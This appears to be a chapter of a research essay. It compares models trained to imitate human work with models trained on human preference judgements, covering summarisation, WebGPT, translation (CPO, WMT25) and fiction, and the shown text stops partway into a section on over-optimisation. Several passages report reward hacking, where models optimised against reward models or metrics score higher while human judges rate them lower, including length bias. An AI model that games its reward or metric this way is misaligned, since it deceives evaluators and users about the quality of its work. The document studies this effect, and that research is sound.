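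The same company's workers supplied both the training data and the final verdicts, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". High win rates therefore show that training fitted the model to the judges' taste, which wasn't the researchers' goal. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn to please judges better than human writers do, but it's poor evidence that the model could summarise better than people.

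### A second attempt with better judges

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tried again with larger models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They started preference training from models already fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries. The biggest change was that they collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check than in the continuous system of 2019. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company paid about 80 contractors by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. The researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room and showed them where they disagreed.

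This seems to have worked. On one set of paired summaries, the judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. The data were still noisy, because most comparisons went to a single judge. Where three judges had seen the same pair, using the majority view raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

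The judges worked for thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. The material was narrow, since roughly two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

In the main test, judges compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model 61% of the time. An imitator ten times its size won only 43% of its comparisons. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model did better still, at about 70%. (With much heavier optimisation, quality fell.)

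### How much of the gain was length?

The preference-trained models had learned to write close to the limit of 48 tokens, because the judges tended to like longer summaries. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues added length to a model of the judges' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c × log(length of A / length of B))

Here s is each system's score, and c measures how strongly the judges favour longer summaries. Once s and c are fitted to the data, setting the last term to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the larger model's win rate from about 70% to 65%. On the scale inside the brackets, this is a drop from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for about a quarter of the model's lead over the Reddit users. It also accounted for about a third of the gap between that model and an imitator of the same size.

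Correcting for length may also remove some real quality, because a longer summary can be better when it includes something the shorter one omits. How much judges care about length also depends on the material. *DecipherPref* (2023), an analysis of what drives people's choices between summaries, reports a clear preference for longer summaries of news but a weaker one for Reddit posts.

Judges also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-trained models beat the imitators on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger preference-trained model scored 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit users and 20% for the imitator of the same size.

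Copying doesn't explain the improvement this time. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's word pairs that appeared in the same order in the post, and found 46% for the larger preference-trained model and 49% for the matching imitator.

### Does a likelier summary mean a better one?

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether an imitator's probabilities can measure the quality of summaries. For pairs of summaries by the same model, they checked how often the judges had chosen the one that a 6.7-billion-parameter imitator gave the higher probability, and how often the judges had chosen the one that the reward model scored higher.

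| Who wrote both summaries | Judges chose the more probable one | Judges chose the one with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-parameter imitator | 62% | 71% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter imitator | 54% | 70% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model | 47% | 62% |

The more probable of two summaries was usually the better one when a weak model wrote them, perhaps because improbable text from such a model often contains a serious mistake. For summaries from the best model, probability predicted which was better no more accurately than chance. This is roughly what we would expect if imitation helps a model avoid bad writing but doesn't help it judge which of two good summaries is better.

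This comparison makes the imitator look worse than it should because every extra token lowers a summary's probability. The more probable summary was the longer one in only 26% to 30% of pairs, while judges chose the longer one slightly more than half the time. Using the average probability per token might remove some of the decline.

### What the imitator was imitating

The models trained to imitate human summaries performed much as the ceiling argument predicts. In 43% of comparisons, evaluators preferred the largest model's summary to one by the people it had learned from, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model earned perfect scores almost as often as those people did. Both results used temperature 0. Stiennon and colleagues had found that very low temperatures worked best for this task, so cancelling random errors may have helped, but not enough for the largest model to outperform the people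 it imitated. One likely reason is that a good summary can take many forms.

The preference-trained models exceeded the average of the human summaries, but that was a low bar. Reddit users write their summaries unpaid, often as a joke or an afterthought, for readers who have the whole post in front of them. The judges in this project assessed how well a summary would serve someone who could read nothing else. The young man with the beach date had no reason to meet that standard when he wrote his summary, and a model trained to imitate thousands of people like him had no way to learn it.

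The two models therefore differed in more than training method, because the preference-trained model learned from people who had studied the researchers' instructions and the imitator learned from people who had never seen them. In a fairer test, the researchers would have paid the same contractors to spend the same number of hours writing the best summaries they could, and then trained an imitator on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and say that it would have been "prohibitively expensive". In a review that NeurIPS published alongside *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), a reviewer also regretted that the paper compared its models with so few summarisation systems from other teams.

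The experiment therefore shows that learning from careful judges works better than imitating summaries that were written carelessly. It can't separate the benefit of judging from the benefit of better instructions and more effort. OpenAI also wrote that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance" because people could write better summaries.

### An imitator that beat its references

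The team also tried the Reddit-trained models on news articles, without any further training. Judges rated these summaries from 1 to 7, along with several others:

| Summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, fine-tuned on the news highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| The human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter imitator of the highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
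| 6.7-billion-parameter model, preference-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter imitator of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

Preference training on Reddit posts carried over quite well to news, raising the rating of news summaries from 4.41 to 5.25. This nearly matched the rating of a model of the same size trained on news highlights. By contrast, fine-tuning on Reddit users' summaries left the model slightly worse at summarising news than a pretrained model with a few good examples in its prompt. The judges' preferences seem to apply more widely than the Reddit users' ways of writing summaries.

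OpenAI went further and said that, after adjusting for length, judges rated the preference-trained model above the human highlights. The evidence for this is weak. Among the model's own summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 higher. Extending that trend to the highlights' length of 314 characters gives a predicted rating of 5.25 + 1.39 × 0.87 = 6.46. But the lengths of the model's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so the prediction is for a length more than four standard deviations above their average, at which nobody had seen the model write.

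T5 matters more for the ceiling argument. This Google model had learned to imitate these same highlights, with no preference training, and its summaries scored 0.38 points higher than the highlights at almost exactly the same length. This refutes a ceiling at the average quality of the references, if that ceiling is supposed to hold however people use the model. T5's summaries came from beam search, which keeps several promising partial summaries at each step in order to find a very likely complete one. Like a low temperature, beam search favours outputs to which the model assigns high probability, so the proof about sampling at temperature 1 doesn't apply. The result doesn't refute a ceiling at the best single source, because the highlights came from many editors, and the best editor's highlights may have scored well above 5.92.

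T5's success probably had a lot to do with flaws in the highlights. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to its highlights, so they looked at 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, the first three sentences led by at least 3 points out of 7. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of those 20 cases, often because the editor assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article, which a judge who saw only the article would naturally take for invention.

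A model that looks for the most likely summary may avoid such faults, since it can't easily guess which outside fact a particular editor would add. T5 also stayed close to the text. About 69% of its word pairs appeared in the article in the same order, compared with 37% for the highlights. But models trained to imitate the highlights don't always avoid these faults, since OpenAI's own scored slightly below the highlights.

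An article's first three sentences outscore the highlights mostly because of their length. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that these sentences would have scored 5.68 at the highlights' length, still slightly above the highlights' 5.54. They point out that even a perfect imitation of the highlights would therefore do no better than a one-line program that copies the first three sentences. One of the conference's reviewers wondered whether such a dataset could support serious research.

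### Training on corrected drafts

People can also criticise a summary in words, which conveys more than choosing between two summaries. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used such criticism to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 wrote a summary, and one of the researchers wrote a criticism of it. The model then wrote 20 revisions, and a program kept the one whose content most resembled the criticism. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions with the ordinary log-likelihood loss.

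The resulting model, trained using only 100 criticisms, beat Reddit users' own summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the uncorrected first drafts. The researchers judged the summaries themselves and used just 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) then ran a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. This time the team hired 31 experienced annotators. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator compared two of the model's summaries, criticised a third, and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. In a separate check, evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time.

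That figure lets us compare OpenAI's 2020 model with the paid annotators. The model's summaries beat the Reddit users' summaries 70% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across the two studies, they would have beaten the paid annotators' summaries about 48% of the time. This estimate is rough because the judges and exact procedures differed, but it suggests that the model was about as good as a person who was trying to write a good summary.

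Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on different kinds of summary and had evaluators rank the models' summaries of 698 new posts against the annotators' summaries. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model trained on the 5,000 comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries by the instruction-following model. The evaluation had two rounds, and not every method was in both.

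| Method | Wins against annotators, round 1 | Wins against annotators, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first drafts | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the corrected drafts | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 summaries by the instruction-following model | – | 45.1% |
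| Best of 64 summaries by the model fine-tuned on corrected drafts | – | 50.8% |

Surprisingly, training on corrected drafts beat training on human summaries, even though the human summaries were clearly better. Evaluators preferred the human summaries to the first drafts 83% of the time, and the corrected drafts to the first drafts 69% of the time.

The team's explanation is that model-written text is easier for GPT-3 to imitate. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3's average loss was 1.37 on the corrected drafts and 1.61 on the human summaries, and the fine-tuned models showed the same pattern on new examples. The explanation is plausible, but the difference in loss doesn't prove it. If human writers are less predictable, the loss on their summaries would be higher even if the model imitated both kinds of text equally well. The team also found that training on corrected drafts moved GPT-3 further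 from its starting point than training on human summaries did, and suggested that this might account for some of the gain.

The gap may not need much explanation. It was 2.4 percentage points in round 1, where each figure had a standard error of 1.7. It shrank to 0.6 points in round 2, when evaluators ranked the same summaries alongside a different set of competing summaries. It is safer to conclude that the corrected drafts were about as useful for training as much better human summaries. That still undermines the idea that an imitator's quality depends only on the quality of its demonstrations.

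The model trained to imitate the annotators' summaries is also the closest thing to the baseline that Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford. Its demonstrations were good and written to clear instructions, and it sampled at temperature 1 with only mild truncation. A perfect imitator would have won half its comparisons with the annotators' summaries, but this model won 29% in one round and 35% in the other. With 5,000 demonstrations, its performance was limited by how well it could imitate the annotators, and it was still well below their level.

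Training on comparisons worked better than training on summaries written by annotators, and the comparisons took less time to collect. Annotators took about 62 seconds on average to compare two summaries and 196 seconds to write an ideal one, so 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 summaries about 272. When a model trained on comparisons chose the best of 64 generated summaries, its choice beat the annotators' summaries 45% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than summaries from a model trained to imitate the annotators.

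The comparison somewhat favoured the selection method. It used a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, while the imitator started from plain GPT-3. Selection also required 64 attempts for every answer. But without selection, the instruction-following model did worse than the imitator in round 1, so its earlier training can't explain the result by itself.

### Paying for better human summaries

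By 2022, researchers could get good summaries from a model just by asking for them. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared an instruction-following GPT-3 with BRIO, then among the best systems fine-tuned on news summaries. They used 200 articles that CNN and the BBC had published that spring, to rule out memorised answers. They gave participants no definition of quality and asked which summaries they would want to see while browsing. The participants strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though they scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written reference summaries.

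BRIO's failures show how literally a model trained to imitate can follow its data. Its BBC version was trained on a dataset that removes the first sentence of each article and treats it as the summary of the rest. Given complete articles, the model produced very poor summaries about 30% of the time. One reads "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus", which looks like a photo credit. Goyal and colleagues replaced the worst of these by hand before the test, and BRIO still lost. They compared the models only with each other, so their results don't show how either compares with a capable human writer.

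Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) addressed that question in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They first had annotators rate the standard references alongside summaries by several models, for 100 articles from each dataset. Annotators marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
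|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | Human references | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Pegasus, fine-tuned on the references | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Instruct Davinci, prompt only | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| BBC | Human references | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| BBC | Pegasus, fine-tuned on the references | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BBC | Instruct Davinci, prompt only | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

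Pegasus, another Google model, was trained to imitate these references and outscored them on all six measures. Like T5, it used beam search. This result came from different judges and a second dataset, so T5's result is much less likely to be a fluke. However, when the team gave Instruct Davinci, an instruction-following GPT-3, five of the weak BBC references as examples in its prompt, the share of its summaries that were faithful fell from 97% to 77%.

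To get better human summaries, the team then used a trial to select six freelance writers with experience of blog posts or marketing copy, and paid them $4 an article for summaries of about 50 words. Annotators rated these summaries far above the references and about level with Instruct Davinci's. The writers' summaries were slightly more coherent (4.39 against 4.26), while the model's were slightly more relevant (4.40 against 4.26) and more often faithful (98% against 93%).

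Six judges each read the same 100 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. The team had adjusted the model's prompt so that both kinds averaged just over 50 words, which removed the advantage of length. Overall, the judges liked the two kinds equally.

This tie is much more informative than the 96% figure from 2019, because the writers had clear instructions and a reason to do well. But they had only 12 to 15 minutes for each article and weren't specialists, so the model matched competent freelancers, and the best human editors might have done better. The tie is also weak evidence about the cause, since OpenAI hadn't published exactly how it trained Instruct Davinci. The team suggests that human feedback may have contributed, but also lists the quality of the training summaries and the variety of tasks as possible causes.

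One of the judges had also been one of the six writers, who all wrote summaries largely in their own words. This person preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though the model copied much longer stretches of the article. If people often like work that differs from what they would write themselves, their comparisons contain information that their demonstrations lack. One person's choices are slight evidence that they do, and the team says the idea needs more analysis.

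The judges also agreed with each other little more than if they had chosen at random, scoring 0.07 for overall preference on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Each had a fairly stable preference for either the model or the writers, and these preferences cancelled out in the average. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues concluded that summaries of single news articles might be nearing the limit of what such tests can measure. Today's models are far more capable than Instruct Davinci, which dates from 2022, but a 50-word summary leaves little room for the difference to show. Once both summaries are accurate and cover the main points, judges choose between them largely by taste.

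## Tests on question answering, translation and creative writing

The summarisation experiments compared a model trained on the judgements of careful people with one trained on summaries by careless writers. Nakano and colleagues largely avoided this mismatch in care in WebGPT, a 2021 question-answering system. One pool of 56 contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, and the instructions for both tasks stressed very similar criteria.

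### Answering questions with a web browser

The questions, such as why we decided that certain words were "bad", came mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model reads a text description of a web page and issues a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. After at most 100 of these actions, it writes an answer that cites its quotations. The contractors used a graphical version of this text-based browser. On average, they took about 15 minutes to produce a demonstration. Comparing two answers took them about 10 minutes on average, because they had to consider whether the quoted sources supported each answer's claims.

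The team collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, and used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the final reward models. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, they report these contests:

| Contest | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 answers against the demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 answers against a single answer by the imitator | 68% |
| Reinforcement-learning model against the imitator | 58% |

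The comparison that matters most for the ceiling, between the imitator and the demonstrators, is missing, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate. The model that used selection from 64 attempts won 56% of comparisons with the demonstrators, which corresponds to a lead of log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24, and 68% of comparisons with the imitator, a lead of 0.75. The imitator is therefore about 0.51 behind the demonstrators and should beat them σ(−0.51) = 37% of the time. The same calculation gives about 45% for the reinforcement-learning model. Both estimates depend on the formula's assumptions. If they are roughly right, the imitator was well below the demonstrators, reinforcement learning closed more than half of the gap, and only selection from 64 attempts took the model past them.

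The model researched the question afresh in each of those 64 attempts, while a demonstrator researched each question only once. Nakano and colleagues point out that the extra attempts let the model visit many more websites and evaluate what it found with hindsight. The 56% therefore reflects more research as well as better judgement.

Nakano and colleagues had conceded that a less noisy imitator might pass 50%, and their own imitator improved with tuning. They used human evaluations and reward-model scores to choose its temperature and the number of passes it made through the demonstrations. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between the imitator and the reinforcement-learning model, so without it they would have overestimated the value of training on judgements. The imitator's reward score also usually kept rising after its loss on unseen demonstrations had reached its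 lowest point, so the imitator that best predicted the demonstrations was not the one that did best by the judges' standard.

More demonstrations would also have helped. Each doubling of their number raised the model's score by about 0.13, so closing a gap of 0.51 would take four doublings, to around 95,000 demonstrations. At 15 minutes each, that is about 24,000 hours of work, compared with 3,600 hours for all the comparisons. This estimate assumes the trend continues, but the gains might well shrink as the model approaches the demonstrators' level.

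The best-of-64 model did better than the average demonstrator, which is the lowest of the possible ceilings. Five contractors provided about half of the data, and the most skilled of them may still have been better than the model. The model also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, but many of those were probably quick replies. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the model's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

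### Did a translation model outscore its references?

Xu and colleagues argue that imitation caps a translation model at the quality of its references, but one of their own tables seems to show an imitator above that level. They took 2,009 sentences in each of several languages from a dataset called FLORES-200. They then compared the human references with translations by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model that had learned from human translations. Two learned metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored the results. These are models trained to predict people's ratings, and here they saw only the source sentence and the translation. Averaged over five languages, the results were:

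| Direction | References (KIWI-XXL) | ALMA (KIWI-XXL) | ALMA's wins by KIWI-XXL | ALMA's wins by XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 85.31 | 88.33 | 73% | 60% |
| From English | 87.85 | 85.62 | 42% | 35% |

The first row is much weaker evidence than it looks. Translators created FLORES-200 by translating English sentences from Wikimedia sites into the other languages. The English "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and ALMA was translating a translation back into English.

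In one example from the paper, the original English reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", meaning that Haiti was on its fifth electoral council under President Martelly. The Chinese version wrongly says that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time. ALMA and GPT-4 both repeated this mistake in their English translations, but Xu and colleagues treat the original English as the flawed version because it leaves out the council's full name. A metric that compares the English only with the Chinese would also tend to score the mistaken translations above the original. The second row does compare ALMA with human translators, and the translators did better.

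Better evidence comes from the test sets of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, because their source texts are not themselves translations. On the 2021 and 2022 tests, ALMA scored 81.50 on KIWI-XXL when translating into English, compared with 80.10 for the human reference translations. When translating from English, it scored 82.66, compared with 83.47 for the references. So ALMA, which was trained to imitate human translations, may have done slightly better than human translators when translating into English. However, it did not learn from these reference translations, and the ones it did learn from may have been better.

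### Contrastive preference optimisation

To get past the references, Xu and colleagues introduced contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a variant of DPO. For each sentence they collected three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself. The two metrics scored all three, and the translations with the highest and lowest average scores became the preferred and rejected ones. People labelled only about 1,000 extra pairs, which made little difference, so nearly all the judgements came from models that had learned to predict human ratings. The loss for each pair is

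loss = −log σ(β log P(preferred) − β log P(rejected)) − log P(preferred)

The first term is DPO's loss without the starting model's probabilities P₀. Dropping them saves memory and time, because training no longer has to run a second model. But this term depends only on the ratio of the two translations' probabilities, so the model could reduce it by making both translations less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability fell faster. The second term, the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred translation, discourages this.

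The team trained ALMA on about 20,000 of these pairs, adjusting only 12 million parameters. Average KIWI-XXL scores on the WMT tests were:

| Translations | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 80.10 | 83.47 |
| GPT-4 | 82.60 | 83.83 |
| ALMA | 81.50 | 82.66 |
| ALMA, fine-tuned on the preferred translations | 81.99 | 82.42 |
| ALMA, trained with DPO | 81.36 | 82.07 |
| ALMA, trained with CPO | 82.43 | 85.74 |

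Training the model only to imitate the preferred translations produced about half of CPO's improvement when translating into English, and no improvement when translating from English. CPO gained 3 points when translating from English and scored higher than both GPT-4 and the references. Judging by these figures, showing the model what to avoid made a large difference.

Xu and colleagues had also used KIWI-XXL to help choose the training data, which could have inflated ALMA's scores on it. They recognised this risk and retrained ALMA on pairs chosen with only one of the two metrics. Scores on the other metric rose almost as much. Scores also rose on BLEURT, a metric from a different family. Finally, they argued that a model can't easily raise a metric's score without translating better, since DPO and plain fine-tuning on the same data had sometimes lowered it. This argument is weak, because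 two methods failing to raise a score doesn't show how a third method raised it.

Human judgements support the claim that CPO improved ALMA's translations. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 pairs of translations from Chinese into English on a scale from 0 to 6. ALMA averaged 4.86 before CPO and 5.16 after it. The new translation was better in 37.5% of cases, worse in 22.2% and tied in the rest. But the raters did not score the reference translations, so only the metrics support the claim that CPO carried the model past human translators. The raters also did not assess translations from English, where the metrics showed the largest gain.

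Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the method and added chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with the reference. For translation from English, with pairs chosen using XCOMET, CPO raised the KIWI-XXL score from 81.17 to 83.60 but lowered chrF from 49.49 to 47.69. When the team removed the human references from the candidates, both scores rose above their starting values, chrF to 50.67 and KIWI-XXL to only 81.97. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the metric, though a lower chrF does not prove harm, because a good translation may use different words from the reference.

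In another test, the human reference was always the preferred translation. Ordinary fine-tuning on those references barely changed the model's XCOMET score for translation into English, from 87.80 to 88.04, but CPO lowered it to 81.95. CPO may have done worse because these pairs mostly taught the model to tell human text from machine text, and so to avoid the kind of sentence it could write well.

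Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained ALMA on pairs drawn only from its own translations, after ranking 50 sampled translations of each sentence. This worked about as well as using GPT-4 and the references, and the results were more consistent across metrics. ALMA could therefore already produce better translations than it usually did, and much of the benefit of preference training doesn't depend on copying a stronger model.

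### What happens when people check the metrics

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the use of the same or related metrics for both tuning and testing "metric interference". They had a model write 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used the COMET metric to choose among them. The average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38. On the same sentences, scores on two other metrics fell, BLEURT slightly from 72.89 to 72.55 and chrF from 43.23 to 39.75.

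Using a different metric for the final test doesn't solve the problem, because many learned metrics have similar designs and training data and so make similar mistakes. The team found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. They expect the distortion to be weaker when a metric is used to train a model than when it picks each answer, but they did not test preference-based training.

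WMT's 2025 competition provided such a test on a large scale. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had used reinforcement learning with XCOMET and a language model's ratings as its reward. Automatic metrics ranked it first for every language pair but one. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, then had professional annotators score the leading systems and the human references out of 100. In all six of the pairs below, Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking:

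| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 89.2 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 70.5 |

The Arabic result is so bad because systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. Metrics usually have no input that specifies the target language, so they can easily fail to penalise this. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports a related weakness in the metric MetricX. Scrambling letters in a reference lowered a translation's score by 8.1 points on average, while replacing the reference with one in the wrong language lowered it by only 0.8.

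Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on metrics, and metrics exaggerated its quality, severely in some languages. But human evaluators scored it above the professional translator's reference in 7 of the 15 language pairs that had one. The competition can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because nobody entered the same model without it.

Other systems have also surpassed the human references. The best system overall in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the reference in 10 language pairs, and the references reached the top group in only 6 of 15. This is a recent change. According to Kim and colleagues, who checked some of WMT's expert evaluations, references ranked first in five of the six language pairs they checked from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024.

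The references are fallible, as Xu and colleagues had said. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of their segments, depending on the language pair, though these percentages partly reflect how strict the annotators were. In 2022, annotators marked errors in 86% of the English–Chinese reference's segments, but it still ranked first of 13 systems. Kocmi and colleagues note that WMT's translators are professionals, but that their work is not necessarily edited as a published book or a sworn translation would be. A model that could only match these references would be well below the best that people can do.

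The annotators also make mistakes. A researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 documents translated from English into Serbian and found that annotators had missed some nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. After the recheck, Gemini still had fewer errors than the human translator. Exceptionally natural and idiomatic passages made up 4.2% of the words in the human translations, compared with about 3.5% in Gemini's.

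Developers have begun to replace the older metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human evaluations, and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. GPT-5.6 Sol may score translations more accurately, but a model both trained and tested on its ratings would face the same interference.

### Imitating novelists

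A model that imitates Reddit summaries or translation references has a low standard to match. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used much better sources. The task was to write up to 450 words about a given scene in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux.

The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They received $75 per excerpt and had no deadline. Each got 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

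For 30 of the authors, all living, the team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to write each passage from its description. They left out the passages on which the test scenes were based. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was compared with three by the human writers.

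The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. None of them knew which excerpts came from a model. To judge style, they saw the author's original passage as well. They chose the AI excerpt this often:

| Readers and question | Models given a prompt | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
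| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

(The paper gives its main results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic. For the experts' 74%, the odds ratio is 8.16, because it divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, and so squares the ordinary odds of 2.86 to 1. The percentages for fine-tuned models are the paper's own, and those for prompted models come from applying the same conversion to its odds ratios.)

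Fine-tuning on an author's books therefore reversed the experts' preference. On quality, the experts favoured the fine-tuned models by a fairly small margin, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, which looks like a stronger result, but those figures combine the judgements of 21 general readers and only three experts for each pair.

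The experiment shows that a model can learn enough from excellent writing to imitate it better than skilled people can. It doesn't show that the model surpassed the novelists it learned from, because no reader judged whether it wrote better than they did. The model was compared with other people imitating the same novelists, and those people may well write better in their own voices. They had also received only 20 passages, while the model had trained on everything the novelist had published.

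OpenAI had already given GPT-4o preference-based training before it was fine-tuned, so the result did not come from imitation alone. The two columns of the table also differ in more than fine-tuning, because the first averages over three models and 50 authors. Still, all three prompted models were commercial chatbots that had been through preference-based training, and the experts disliked their work but changed their minds after a further round of imitation.

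This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed the models' usual mannerisms. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram rated as more AI-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning. The amount of text available for an author made no clear difference to how often readers chose the model's excerpt, which also suggests that losing the default style mattered more than learning every detail of the author's work.

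Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI writing in 62% afterwards. They also examined the reasons that the experts and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often picked the excerpt that was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

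Because of these standards, general readers thought the prompted models' excerpts were better written than the human ones, while experts thought they were much worse. If developers collected comparisons from general readers, preference-based training would move a model towards prose that the experts had rejected. General readers' agreement with one another on quality was also barely above chance in that round, at 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts.

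## The limits set by human judges

Training on comparisons can improve a model only in ways that its judges notice. The reward model adds a further limit, because it learns from a small sample of the judges' choices and must predict the rest.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation with human judges. They trained a series of summarisation models against an early version of their reward model, varying the weight of the KL penalty so that some models stayed close to the starting model and others moved far away. Judges then compared each model's summaries with the Reddit users' own. Models that moved a little from the starting model wrote better summaries, as the reward model had predicted. In models that moved further, the predicted preference kept rising while the judges' preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were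 negatively correlated with the judges' choices.

The reward model had learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries, so its scores for unusual ones were extrapolations. Some extrapolated scores are too high, and training to maximize the score tends to favor the summaries that receive them.

One weakness of the reward model was a bias toward longer summaries. Judges made small edits to improve some summaries, and the largest reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. A model could therefore raise its score by adding words that the judges did not want.

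Simple metrics are easier to over-optimise than reward models. When the team used ROUGE to pick the best of n summaries, quality peaked at a smaller n, and at a much lower level, than when it used a reward model.

### The shape of the decline

Tracing this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the small reward models and used the large one to measure how much the answers had really improved.

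Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. These formulas fitted the results:

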